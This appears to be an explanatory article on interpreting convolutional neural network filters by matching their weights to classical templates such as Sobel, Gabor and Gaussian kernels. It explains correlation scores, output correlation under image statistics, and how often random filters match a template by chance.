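# Matching learned convolutional filters to hand-made templates: what a resemblance shows about a network's computation

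## How a template gives a learned filter its name

Convolutional neural networks are machine-learning models, most common in image recognition, that process a picture by sliding small grids of numbers across it. Each grid is called a *filter*, or kernel, and typical sizes include 3×3 and 7×7. The numbers in a filter, called weights, start at random values, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well. A trained network can therefore have thousands of filters with no description of what any of them does. To describe a filter, researchers often compare it with a *template*, a kernel that a person designed for a stated purpose, such as finding edges or blurring. If the learned weights look like an edge template, the researchers report the filter as an edge detector.

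Calling a learned filter an "edge detector" is a claim about what the network does with pictures, but the filter's resemblance to a template is only a similarity between two grids. How well that similarity supports the claim depends on the arithmetic of the filter's layer.

### A filter as a sliding weighted sum

At each position, the network multiplies every weight in the kernel by the input number beneath it and adds up the products. The sum becomes the output at that position, and the kernel moves on. Here is a common edge kernel beside a small patch of pixel brightnesses, dark on the left and bright on the right:

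```
kernel             patch
-1   0   1         10  10  10  50  50
-2   0   2         10  10  10  50  50
-1   0   1         10  10  10  50  50
```

The kernel fits over the patch in three places. Over the leftmost three columns, the negative and positive products cancel, and the sum is 0. One column further right, the kernel's left side lies on 10s and its right side on 50s. The top and bottom rows each give −10 + 50 = 40, and the middle row gives twice that, for a total of 160. The last position also gives 160, so the output is 0, 160, 160, with large numbers wherever the kernel straddles the boundary.

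If the bright side is on the left, the same boundary produces −160. A boundary between a dark top and a bright bottom produces 0, because the kernel's left and right sides then cover the same brightness values. Adding 100 to every pixel changes none of these results, because the weights sum to zero.

Strictly speaking, this operation is cross-correlation. Convolution in signal processing first rotates the kernel by 180 degrees. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that the two are interchangeable when the network learns the kernel. The difference matters again when learned weights are compared with a textbook template. Rotating the edge kernel above by 180 degrees reverses all its signs, so a comparison that ignores the rotation can mistake a dark-to-bright filter for a bright-to-dark one.

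### Channels, units and types of layer

A layer takes in a stack of maps of numbers, called *channels*, and produces another stack. A colour photograph enters as three channels (red, green and blue), and deeper layers commonly have hundreds. In a *standard convolution*, every output channel has a separate grid for every input channel. The layer slides each grid over its input channel and sums the results position by position. The filter for one output channel is therefore a stack of grids, and comparing it with a single 3×3 template requires picking one grid or averaging them.

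The layer usually then adds a *bias*, one learned constant per output channel, and applies a *nonlinearity*, a fixed function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. An output channel together with its bias and nonlinearity is called a *unit*. The bias and nonlinearity affect what the unit detects, even when the nine weights stay the same. With a bias of zero and a ReLU, a unit with the edge kernel outputs 160 at the dark-to-bright boundary and 0 at its mirror image, so it detects only one polarity. With a bias of −200, it outputs 0 at both and responds only to boundaries with higher contrast.

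Some networks split a convolution into two layers. A *depthwise convolution* applies a separate grid to each input channel and does not mix channels. A *pointwise convolution*, also called a 1×1 convolution, takes weighted sums across channels at each position and ignores neighbouring positions. This split is usually meant to reduce the number of weights. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) explains that, with C input channels, C output channels and k×k grids, a standard convolution needs k²C² weights and the depthwise-pointwise pair needs k²C + C². For 96 channels and 7×7 grids, that is 451,584 weights for the standard convolution and 13,920 for the pair.

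The split also makes filters easier to name, because a depthwise filter is a single grid, with no slices to choose among. ConvNeXt, a family of image networks from 2022, typically uses 7×7 depthwise filters, and Lindeberg and colleagues stress that the depthwise step is the only one in a ConvNeXt block that does any spatial filtering. One drawback is that the block's nonlinearity comes after a pointwise convolution has mixed the channels, so it acts on a blend of many filters' outputs.

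### The classical templates

Most small templates come from image processing, and their effect is easy to work out from the numbers.

```
identity        shift           box blur (÷9)   Gaussian blur (÷16)
 0  0  0         0  0  0         1  1  1         1  2  1
 0  1  0         1  0  0         1  1  1         2  4  2
 0  0  0         0  0  0         1  1  1         1  2  1

Sobel, x        Sobel, y        Laplacian       sharpening
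-1  0  1        -1 -2 -1         0  1  0         0 -1  0
-2  0  2         0  0  0         1 -4  1        -1  5 -1
-1  0  1         1  2  1         0  1  0         0 -1  0
```

The identity kernel copies the picture. The shift kernel replaces each pixel with its left neighbour, which moves the picture one pixel to the right. The blur kernels replace each pixel with a local average, and the Gaussian version gives nearer pixels more weight.

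The Sobel kernels, which Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman presented in 1968, are edge kernels, and the worked example uses the x version. *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Nouri, 2025) describes each kernel as a central difference in one direction with mild 1:2:1 smoothing along the other. The sign of the output shows which side of the boundary is brighter.

The Laplacian compares a pixel with its four neighbours. It gives zero on a flat area or a steady ramp of brightness, and it responds to spots, thin lines and the two flanks of an edge. Subtracting it from the identity, which reverses its signs and adds one to the centre, gives the sharpening kernel. Yet on a uniform grey patch the Laplacian outputs 0, while the sharpening kernel returns the grey unchanged.

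Larger templates usually begin as continuous functions, which researchers then sample on a grid. The simplest is the Gaussian, a round blob whose width σ sets how far it spreads. A *difference of Gaussians* is a narrow blob minus a wide one:

$$D(x,y)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_1^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma_1^2}-\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_2^2}\,e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma_2^2},\qquad \sigma_1<\sigma_2$$

A difference-of-Gaussians template subtracts a wide Gaussian blob from a narrow one, leaving a positive centre and a negative ring. It responds to a bright spot on a darker surround. It does not respond to uniform brightness, because the two blobs have the same total weight and cancel out.

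A *Gabor function* is a striped wave under a Gaussian window. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$G(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)-\phi\right)$$

Here A sets the overall strength, σ the width of the window, λ the spacing of the stripes and θ the direction across them. The phase φ shifts the stripes within the window. At φ = 0 a bright stripe sits in the middle, so the template matches a line. At φ = π/2 the middle holds a transition from dark to bright, so the template matches an edge.

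The first derivative of a Gaussian, which is the Gaussian multiplied by −x/σ², also has one bright lobe beside one dark lobe. On a 3×3 grid, the nine sampled values of a Gabor function with θ = 0, φ = π/2 and σ of about 0.85 are in exactly the same proportions as the Sobel x kernel, for any stripe spacing above two pixels. The Gaussian derivative of the same width gives the same grid with its signs reversed. "Sobel", "Gabor" and "Gaussian derivative" then describe the same pattern of weights, apart from sign, even though the names come from different theories. A 7×7 grid has room for a Gabor function's extra stripes, so the names can describe different patterns there.

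People seldom use such kernels alone. *Filter Banks*, a chapter of an MIT computer-vision textbook, defines a filter bank as a collection of filters, each tuned to extract a different image feature. Similarly, a *template bank* is the set of all templates that one analysis compares with a learned filter to name it.

### From the visual cortex to the first layer

Dennis Gabor introduced his functions in 1946, in one dimension. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges and bars at particular orientations. Gabor functions became a classical model of a simple cell's receptive field, the pattern of light and dark that drives it, and the difference of Gaussians became one for cells with a round centre and an opposing surround. *Filter Banks* treats the resemblance between Gabor filters and some cortical receptive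 fields as a hint that these filters are a good basis for representing images.

The terms for describing these filters already existed when networks began to learn them from large collections of photographs. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the ImageNet image classification contest with a deep convolutional network whose first-layer filters resembled Gabor functions and blobs of colour. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) that the same two shapes appeared across datasets and quite different training objectives, some of which used no labels. The shapes were so common, they wrote, that any other result on natural images made people suspect poorly chosen settings or a software bug.

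Yosinski and colleagues also measured how general those filters were. They trained an eight-layer network on half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, copied its first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the classes. With one or two layers copied, the new network performed almost as well as one trained entirely on that second half. This is good evidence that first-layer filters are useful beyond the task that produced them. The result doesn't depend on what the filters are called, so it can't show whether "Gabor" correctly describes what they compute.

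Gabor-like filters do not always appear. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) examined the first layers of networks trained with four learning rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and included an untrained network for comparison. All five sets of filters showed patches that oppose one colour to another, without the oriented stripes, even though the untrained network had learned nothing. A measure of how far a single frequency dominates each filter averaged 1.99 for backpropagation, the standard training method, and 1.73 for random weights, with standard deviations of about 0.5.

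Researchers still name filters after the templates they resemble. *The Shape of Events* (2026) sorts the 64 first-layer channels of ResNet-34, a widely used image network, into functional types, one of which it labels "Gabor-like Edge Detectors". Its description of that type begins with the filters' orientations and spatial frequencies, which resemble those of Gabor filters. The same sentence ends with a statement about function, that the filters retain sensitivity to the edges that make up shape and suppress fine texture.

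### The inference from shape to function

Spelled out, the reasoning behind such labels has four steps:

1. Read the weights of a filter from the trained network.
2. Score them against every template in a bank.
3. Give the filter the name of the template with the highest score.
4. Conclude that the network performs the operation for which the template was designed.

Babaiee and colleagues extracted eight 7×7 patterns, the "master key filters", from a trained ConvNeXt V2 network. Lindeberg and colleagues then described one as a Gaussian blob, one as a local sharpening operation and the other six as first-derivative filters, four of them off-centre. These descriptions are examples of names in the sense of the third step. Determining whether the network blurs, sharpens and differentiates requires a different kind of evidence.

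Reading the weights is nearly mechanical but still takes some judgement. The evidence is the network itself, with an exact account of its layers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image network in which a pointwise convolution often precedes a larger one. They multiplied the two together and displayed the product as a single grid, acknowledging that this leaves out a nonlinearity between them.

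The score is usually a Pearson correlation between the filter's weights and the template's. Interpreting it requires evidence, because a correlation of 0.8 is impressive only if filters with no real relation to the templates rarely score that high against the same bank. The relevant comparison is therefore with a *null distribution*, the scores expected from such unrelated filters.

A learned filter is named after the template it matches best, so the name depends on which templates are in the bank. If the bank has no Gabor functions, no filter can be named a Gabor filter. The evidence for judging a match is the score of the second-best template and a check on whether the starting weights, the network design or the statistics of photographs would have produced the same shape anyway.

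Establishing what a filter does requires running the network. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain InceptionV1 units detect curves, and offered them as a toolkit for studying other features. They generated images that excite the units most, and collected the photographs that do so. They tested the units on artificial curves, and rotated pictures to see one unit stop responding as the unit tuned to the next orientation started. They read a curve-detecting procedure from the weights, examined how later units use the output, and set all the weights by hand to see whether the rebuilt units behaved like the originals. Matching a filter to a template falls under reading the weights, which is one of the seven arguments.

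*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) separates four claims that "this neuron detects curves" can include: that curves themselves activate the neuron, rather than something that merely accompanies them; that it responds to many kinds of curves; that it has no unrelated second function; and that it and its relatives together cover every orientation.

Weights alone provide more support for such claims in the first layer than in later layers. The first layer's input is the image itself, so a unit's weights, bias and nonlinearity determine its response to every possible image. In later layers, each input channel is the output of an earlier unit. A Sobel-shaped grid of weights there still subtracts one side from the other, but the values it subtracts are the earlier unit's responses. If that unit responds to fur, the grid marks where fur begins or ends, and it may not respond at all to a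 sharp edge between two smooth surfaces.

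## What the correlation score measures and what it ignores

The Laplacian and the sharpening kernel correlate at −0.998, so apart from the sign, the usual score hardly distinguishes them, even though only the sharpening kernel responds to uniform grey. The score compares the pattern of the weights after removing their average and size, but on photographs the average can matter more than the pattern.

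### From the dot product to the correlation

Write the weights of a learned filter row by row as a list f, and those of a template as a list t. Each list has n numbers, 9 for a 3×3 grid and 49 for a 7×7 grid. The *dot product* multiplies matching weights and adds up the results:

$$f\cdot t=\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i t_i$$

A filter does the same thing to a patch of an image, so the dot product is also the filter's response to a patch that looks exactly like the template. It doubles if the weights double, which makes it a poor measure of shape. *Cosine similarity* removes that dependence by dividing by the lengths of the two lists, where the length ‖f‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights:

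$$\cos(f,t)=\frac{f\cdot t}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The result is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, −1 when they are in the same proportions with the signs reversed, and 0 when the two lists are perpendicular. The *Pearson correlation* r is the cosine similarity of the two lists after each has lost its own mean, f̄ or t̄:

$$r(f,t)=\frac{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

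For example, a filter whose three rows are all −1, 0, 1 (the Prewitt kernel) can be scored against the Sobel x kernel. The dot product is 8 and the squared lengths are 6 and 12, so the cosine is 8/√72, or 0.94. Both kernels sum to zero, so the Pearson correlation is also 0.94. Adding 1 to every weight of the filter changes each row to 0, 1, 2, which lowers the cosine to 0.60 but leaves the Pearson correlation at 0.94.

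### The score as a least-squares fit

Researchers sometimes arrive at the same score without mentioning correlation. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace each learned filter f with a rescaled and shifted copy of a template. They looked for the template t and the numbers a and b that minimize the squared differences between the weights of a·t + b and those of f.

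Their shortcut is to centre the template and scale it to length 1 beforehand. Call the result t̂. The best values are then

$$a=\hat t\cdot f,\qquad b=\bar f .$$

The number a equals r times the length of the centred filter, so the squared distance that remains after the fit is

$$\sum_i (f_i-a\hat t_i-b)^2=(1-r^2)\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2 .$$

The sum on the right does not depend on the template, so the best-fitting template, the one with the smallest distance, also has the largest r². The quantity 1 − r² is the share of the variance among the filter's weights that the template does not explain.

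| Correlation r | Weight variance explained | Weight variance left over | Length of the leftover, relative to the centred filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 10% | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 19% | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 36% | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 51% | 0.71 |

Published work has accepted correlations as low as those in the lower rows. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, grouped more than a million trained filters by mean-centred cosine similarity. They counted a 7×7 filter as classified if its dissimilarity to the nearest reference pattern, one minus the cosine, was below 0.3. That admits any filter with r above 0.7, even if the pattern accounts for slightly less than half of the weight variance. For 5×5 filters the limit was 0.2, which leaves up to 36% of the variance unexplained.

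The fitted kernel a·t + b also has exactly the same sum of weights as the learned filter, because b is the learned filter's mean weight. When researchers replace the filter with this kernel, the response to uniform brightness therefore stays the same, whatever the template, so the replacement keeps a property of the original that the template's name doesn't describe.

### Size, sign and sum

Doubling every weight in a filter doubles its outputs but leaves its correlation with the template unchanged. Whether the difference in scale matters depends on the operations that follow. In the first worked example, the Sobel kernel gives 160 at the boundary, so with a bias of −100 and a ReLU, the unit outputs 60. If the kernel's weights are halved, it gives 80, the bias brings this to −20, and the ReLU outputs 0.

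In a depthwise layer, a filter's scale matters less because the following pointwise convolution can multiply each channel by any number. Babaiee and colleagues therefore move the factor a from the filter into the pointwise weights. This is exact when the pointwise layer comes directly after the depthwise layer. But a ConvNeXt block has a normalisation step between the two, which rescales the values at each position using their mean and spread across all channels. Changing one filter's scale changes the mean and spread used for every channel, so moving the factor is only approximate in that case.

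Taking the absolute value or square of r discards its sign, as does a least-squares fit in which the coefficient a may be negative. A dark-to-bright filter and a bright-to-dark filter then receive the same name. A pointwise layer can compensate for a filter's sign as easily as for its size, unless a ReLU comes directly after the filter. The 2024 survey by Babaiee and colleagues kept the sign and grouped patterns with a positive centre ("on-centre") separately from those with a negative centre ("off-centre"). The 2025 least-squares fit can match both with a single template.

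The sum of a filter's weights determines its response to uniform brightness. If every pixel in a patch has the value c, the output is c times the sum. A filter whose weights sum to zero therefore outputs zero on any uniform patch, and one whose weights sum to one outputs c.

Lindeberg and colleagues regard a filter's scale and its base level (a constant added to every weight) as inessential. They argue that later layers can undo the scale and that bias terms can compensate for the base level. The argument about the base level is weak, because a bias adds the same number at every position in the image. A base level b adds b times the sum of the pixels under the kernel, and that sum changes as the kernel moves from a shadow to the sky. A bias can cancel it only if local brightness is the same everywhere.

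This constant matters in Lindeberg and colleagues' own modelling. When they tested the eight master key filters on a uniform input, all eight responses were zero. They explain in a footnote that the extraction procedure had normalised each pattern to sum to zero, so the zero responses are not evidence about what the network learned. The weights of a Gaussian blur must sum to one, so to model the Gaussian-like pattern as a blur, they added about 0.039 to each weight, a value chosen to make the blob as compact as possible, and rescaled the result. The correlation between the original and adjusted patterns is exactly 1, even though the original gives zero on uniform grey and the adjusted one leaves it unchanged.

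The box blur, a classical template, has no correlation score. Its weights are all equal, so subtracting their mean leaves only zeros, and the formula divides zero by zero. An analysis that ranks templates by Pearson correlation therefore cannot identify any filter as a box blur. If a learned filter is nearly uniform, its score with any other template depends entirely on its small deviations from uniformity.

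### From matching weights to matching outputs

When a filter is called a Sobel filter, readers usually expect its output to rise and fall with that of the Sobel kernel, but whether it does depends on the images.

Let x be the list of pixel values in a patch drawn at random from a collection of images, and let C be the table of covariances between every pair of positions in the patch. The output of the filter is f·x. Its variance over the collection is fᵀCf, the variance of the template's output is tᵀCt, and the covariance of the two outputs is fᵀCt. (The notation fᵀCt means: multiply each covariance in the table by the filter's weight at one position and the template's weight at the other, and add everything up.) The correlation between the outputs follows directly:

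$$r_{\text{out}}=\frac{f^{\mathsf T}C\,t}{\sqrt{f^{\mathsf T}C f\;\cdot\;t^{\mathsf T}C\,t}}$$

If all pixels vary equally and are uncorrelated, C drops out and the formula reduces to the cosine of the weights. The formula gives the Pearson correlation instead if the pixels start out independent and each patch's average brightness is then subtracted. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) set aside the average brightness of their 7×7 patches before the analysis, because its statistics differ from those of the rest of the patch. A convolutional layer, however, receives the patch with its average brightness included.

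Pixels in real images are far from independent. *Data-independent Low-complexity KLT Approximations for Image and Video Coding* (2021) describes a correlation of 0.95 between adjacent pixels as a widely adopted assumption for natural images. The following example is a calculation, not a measurement from a trained network, and applies that figure to every pair of pixels in a 3×3 patch.

The filter f = t + 0.2u combines a Sobel template t, scaled to length 1, with a uniform kernel u, also of length 1, whose nine weights are all 1/3. The uniform part makes up less than 4% of f's squared length. The filter would count as a Sobel filter by either score, since its Pearson correlation with the template is 1.00 and its cosine is 1/√1.04, or 0.98.

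Now let each pixel have a variance of 1 and each pair of pixels a covariance of 0.95.

- The edge part of the output has a variance of 0.05. The template subtracts one side of the patch from the other, and nearly everything the pixels have in common cancels.
- The uniform part has a variance of 0.2² × (0.05 + 0.95 × 9), which is 0.344. It adds up exactly what the edge part cancels.
- The two parts are uncorrelated, so the output of f has a variance of 0.394.

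Brightness supplies 0.344 of that 0.394, or about 87%. The outputs of the filter and the template correlate at only √(0.05/0.394), about 0.36.

Giving every pair the same correlation exaggerates the effect. As *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) shows for one set of images, correlation is highest between immediate neighbours and falls off with distance. *Karhunen-Loève Transforms of Autoregressive Windows Based on Matched Symmetry Groups* (2026) describes a common model in which rows and columns contribute separately and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each step. The factor is near 0.95, and measurements range from about 0.9 to 0.98. Repeating the calculation with this model gives a milder result:

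| Pixel correlations | Correlation of the outputs | Share of output variance from brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for every pair | 0.36 | 87% |
| falling with distance, 0.98 per step | 0.48 | 77% |
| falling with distance, 0.95 per step | 0.66 | 57% |
| falling with distance, 0.90 per step | 0.78 | 39% |

According to the same paper, the model is an approximation that may fail for real images at small block sizes. Still, the Pearson correlation of the weights is 1.00 in all four rows.

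Two kernels can also have a low score but produce similar outputs. The identity kernel and the box blur have a cosine of only 0.33 and an undefined Pearson correlation, but when neighbouring pixels correlate at 0.95, their outputs correlate at about 0.98 under both assumptions about distance. Neighbouring pixels are so alike that copying one gives nearly the same picture as averaging nine. Areas where the outputs differ, such as fine texture, are a better test for telling these two kernels apart than average photographs.

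The table C also affects what we can infer about a filter's purpose from its shape. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *Learning how to explain neural networks* with an example that has two inputs. The first input carries a signal, and a random disturbance adds the same amount to both. The best linear filter has the weights 1 and −1, because subtracting the second input removes the disturbance. The filter's purpose is to read the signal in the first input, although its weights resemble a small edge detector, which takes the difference between neighbours. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell from the weights alone which part of the input produces the output. They distinguish the *filter*, which extracts a signal, from the *pattern*, which is the direction in which the input changes when the output does and which can't be found without data.

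The pattern of a linear filter is proportional to Cf. For the filter t + 0.2u, with every pair of pixels correlated at 0.95, the pattern is 0.05 parts edge to 1.72 parts uniform brightness. When this filter, which resembles an edge detector, gives a high output, the patch is typically bright. In tests on VGG16, an older image network, Kindermans and colleagues found that directions learned from data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than its weight vector did, so the problem also arises outside toy examples.

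One reason to leave the data out is that a comparison on sampled data misses behaviour that the sample never triggers. For this reason, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare networks as if their inputs were independent and normally distributed. They compare whole networks built from products instead of ordinary nonlinearities, using a formula of the same form as the output correlation. A matrix M replaces C and determines which differences between weights count, and they choose the M that corresponds to those inputs. In one test, they trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appears in the picture, a change that comparisons on clean pictures do not detect.

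The cosine similarity between a single filter's weights and a template's counts all possible patches equally, including noise that no photograph contains, and a high cosine guarantees similar outputs on such noise. The output correlation measures how closely their outputs match on the images the network processes. An analyst who calls a filter an edge detector generally means that it behaves like one on those images. For a filter beyond the first layer, C has to come from the filter's input channel, not from photographs.

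### The residual and the runner-up

A single number such as r = 0.94 leaves open what the unexplained 11% consists of. The *residual* is the part of the filter that remains after the best fit, f − (a·t + b), and it has a shape of its own. For the Prewitt filter and the Sobel template, it is one third of this grid:

```
-1   0   1
 1   0  -1
-1   0   1
```

This residual has a regular pattern because the two kernels weight the middle row differently. In a trained filter, the same 11% might be random noise left over from training. Averaging the residuals of all filters that share a name helps separate the two cases, because noise tends to cancel while a pattern common to many of the filters remains. Such a pattern suggests that the bank lacks a template.

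The residual's effect on the output depends on its spatial pattern as well as its share of the weight variance. If the correlation between pixels is multiplied by 0.95 with each step, the Prewitt residual produces only about 1.3% as much output variance as the filter, because its alternating rows cancel on smooth images. The outputs of the two kernels then correlate at 0.999, compared with 0.94 for their weights. A smoother residual with the same share of the weight variance could have a much larger effect. The mean weight needs to be reported separately because the fit absorbs it into b, which leaves none of it in the residual. In the brightness example, the residual is exactly zero for this reason.

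The score should also be accompanied by the *runner-up margin*, the gap between the best template and the second best, because patterns named for opposite operations can correlate strongly. Babaiee and colleagues print the weights of all eight master key filters to two decimals, which is enough to correlate the filters with each other. The one that Lindeberg and colleagues call a Gaussian blob and the one they call a local sharpening operation correlate at about 0.91, although the names describe blurring and its reverse. Both have one large central weight, 0.92 in the blob and 0.98 in the sharpening pattern, with much smaller values around it.

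A learned filter that scores 0.90 against the blob could score anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.90 against the sharpening pattern. A score of 0.65 would separate the two descriptions, but at 0.89 the filter's name would depend on a difference of 0.01, which a little noise in the weights could reverse. A table that lists only the winning name and its score doesn't show which case applies.

### How the best score rises

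Because the reported score is the highest in the bank, adding templates can raise it but never lower it. The choice of templates matters as much as their number. The identity kernel correlates at about 0.99 with the sharpening pattern and at 0.93 with the Gaussian blob, again calculated from the printed weights. If the bank included the identity, it would be hard for another template to outscore it on many filters with a dominant centre. The case for "sharpening" would then rest on less than 2% of the weight variance. That remainder could still be important for the outputs, but a score of 0.99 is not evidence of its importance.

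A bank can contain learned patterns instead of kernels that someone designed. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each filter to a single number and then rebuilds it, on the filters they wanted to classify. They generated 10,000 patterns from evenly spaced numbers and kept the closest match for each filter. They then looked at the patterns and assigned names such as "on-centre". A high score in this procedure shows that a filter resembles a pattern common among trained filters. Testing whether that pattern is a difference of Gaussians requires a separate comparison.

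Alignment strongly affects the correlation score of small kernels. The row 0, −1, 1 takes the difference between a pixel and its right neighbour. Shifted one pixel to the left, it becomes −1, 1, 0, which computes the same difference one position over. Yet the two rows correlate at −0.5, and the centred difference −1, 0, 1 correlates with each of them at only 0.5. The score therefore drops steeply for a shift that only moves the output by a pixel or less. This is a practical problem for the master key filters, four of which are roughly half a pixel or more off centre. Lindeberg and colleagues modelled those four with off-centre differences. That choice is reasonable, but it increases the number of templates, since allowing one-pixel shifts in every direction turns each template into nine.

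Tuning a template's free parameters amounts to choosing the best match from an infinite bank of templates. For example, an analyst who tunes a Gaussian template's width to each filter will get a better match than one who fixes the width in advance. Lindeberg and colleagues tried one version with a single width per filter and another with separate horizontal and vertical widths. Under a least-squares fit, the second version must match the eight patterns at least as closely as the first, because it includes every single-width template.

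The kernels with two widths fit the learned filters more closely than those with one width, but they worked less well as replacements. In a trained ConvNeXt V2 network with nothing else changed, the kernels with two widths gave 62.3% accuracy on ImageNet, and those with one width gave 63.8%. The best of the six methods, at 65.7%, matched how widely the weights spread around the centre instead of minimising the distance between weights. It gave less influence to the outer cells, where the learned patterns contain small, irregular values.

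Each extra template, shift or adjustable width gives an unrelated filter another chance to match something, so a null distribution is a fair comparison only if its filters go through the same search.

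## How often a filter matches a template by chance

A 3×3 filter of random numbers correlates with any given template at 0.7 or more, ignoring the sign, about once in 28 tries. A random 7×7 filter does so about twice in 100 million tries. A score of 0.7 therefore means little for a small filter. For a large filter, it may mean less than it seems to, because the 7×7 figure assumes a kind of noise that trained filters do not resemble.

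### The distribution for independent random weights

If a filter's d weights are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution, subtracting their mean leaves a vector that is equally likely to point in any direction in a space of d − 1 dimensions. The filter's Pearson correlation with a template is then the cosine of the angle between this random direction and the template's fixed direction in that space.

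*Asymptotic Optimality of the High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism and Improved Low-Dimensional Mechanisms* (2026) gives the density of that cosine for any number of dimensions. With d − 1 dimensions it becomes

$$p(r)=\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d-1}{2}\right)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d-2}{2}\right)}\,(1-r^2)^{(d-4)/2}.$$

All unit-length filters with the same r lie on a smaller sphere of radius √(1 − r²). The more dimensions that sphere has, the faster its surface area shrinks as r approaches 1, which is why d appears in the exponent. The formula does not depend on the template's shape, so random filters match a Sobel kernel as often as they match a meaningless pattern.

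For the chance that r lies beyond a threshold t in either direction, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) has a formula that here becomes

$$\Pr(|r|\ge t)=I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-2}{2},\tfrac12\right),$$

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistics software includes. The figures in this table are calculations from that formula, not measurements on networks.

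| Filter | Standard deviation of r | r beyond ±0.7 | r beyond ±0.8 | r beyond ±0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.35 | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| 5×5 | 0.20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 7×7 | 0.14 | 2 in 100 million | 5 in a trillion | under 1 in 10¹⁷ |

The geometry is easier to picture with even smaller filters. With three weights, removing the mean leaves a plane, and the possible directions form a circle. A correlation beyond ±0.7 means that the filter points within about 46 degrees of the template or its opposite, and these two ranges cover 51% of the circle. With four weights, the directions form an ordinary sphere, and the matching regions cover 30% of it. With nine weights, the sphere lies in eight-dimensional space, and they cover only 3.6%. Each extra dimension adds ways to point away from the template, and *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*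 (2013) finds that in high dimensions most angles between random directions are close to 90 degrees.

### Chance matches with a whole bank

An analyst who tries 20 templates gives each filter 20 chances to match. If the templates are independent random patterns, the probability that a random 3×3 filter matches at least one of them at a threshold of 0.7 is 1 − (1 − 0.036)²⁰, or about 52%. The probability is 18% at 0.8 and about 2% at 0.9.

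Real templates overlap, which changes the total. These are again calculations for random 3×3 filters at a threshold of 0.7:

- The Sobel x kernel alone matches 3.6% of them.
- Adding the Sobel y kernel, which has no correlation with the first, doubles the rate to 7.2%.
- Adding the Prewitt kernel instead, which correlates with Sobel x at 0.94, raises the rate only to 5.0%.
- The Laplacian and the sharpening kernel together match 3.8%, so in this respect they are nearly a single template.

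However much the templates overlap, the chance that a random filter matches at least one of 20 templates is between 3.6%, the rate for a single template, and 72%, which is 20 times that rate. The rate for a particular bank of templates is easy to estimate by scoring a few thousand random filters against it.

The chance match rate affects any claim about how many filters a bank of templates can match. Suppose 60% of the 3×3 filters in a survey match at least one of 20 such templates at a threshold of 0.7. If 52% of random filters would also match, the survey's match rate would be 60% even if only 17% of its filters were genuine matches and the other 83% were noise.

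### Why independent noise is too easy a comparison

Trained filters tend to be smooth. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, 2022) studied the depthwise filters of ConvNeXt and ConvMixer, two image networks with large filters. It found that neighbouring weights correlate with each other and that most filters have their greatest weight towards the centre.

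If neighbouring weights are alike, 49 of them contain fewer than 49 independent values. One estimate of that smaller number, the *effective dimension*, uses the variances λ of a collection of filters along its principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture as much of the variation as possible:

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

For independent weights with the mean removed, the effective dimension equals d − 1, which is 48 for a 7×7 filter. If the correlation between two weights halves with every step across the grid, the effective dimension falls to about 24, the value for independent noise in a 5×5 filter. The chance of passing the 0.7 threshold then rises from 2 in 100 million to roughly 1 in 10,000. If the correlation falls only to 0.8 of its value with each step, about nine effective dimensions remain and the chance is roughly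 2%, about a million times the chance for independent weights.

These rates are rough because the calculation replaces smooth noise with independent noise in fewer dimensions, which leaves out the effect of the template. Smooth noise resembles a broad gradient fairly often but almost never resembles a checkerboard. Most classical templates are smooth, so these rates are probably too low for them.

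Small filters also vary mainly in fewer directions than they have weights. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) measured how evenly the variance in each layer spreads over the nine principal components, using 1.4 billion 3×3 filters from 647 public models. Its measure is an entropy with base-10 logarithms, so a value H corresponds to about 10ᴴ equally strong directions. The average over all layers was 0.69, or about five directions, and it fell with depth from 0.75 to 0.5, or from about six directions to three. If mean-centred filters varied equally in five directions and the template lay in the space they span, 12% would pass 0.7 by chance, and with four directions 19% would.

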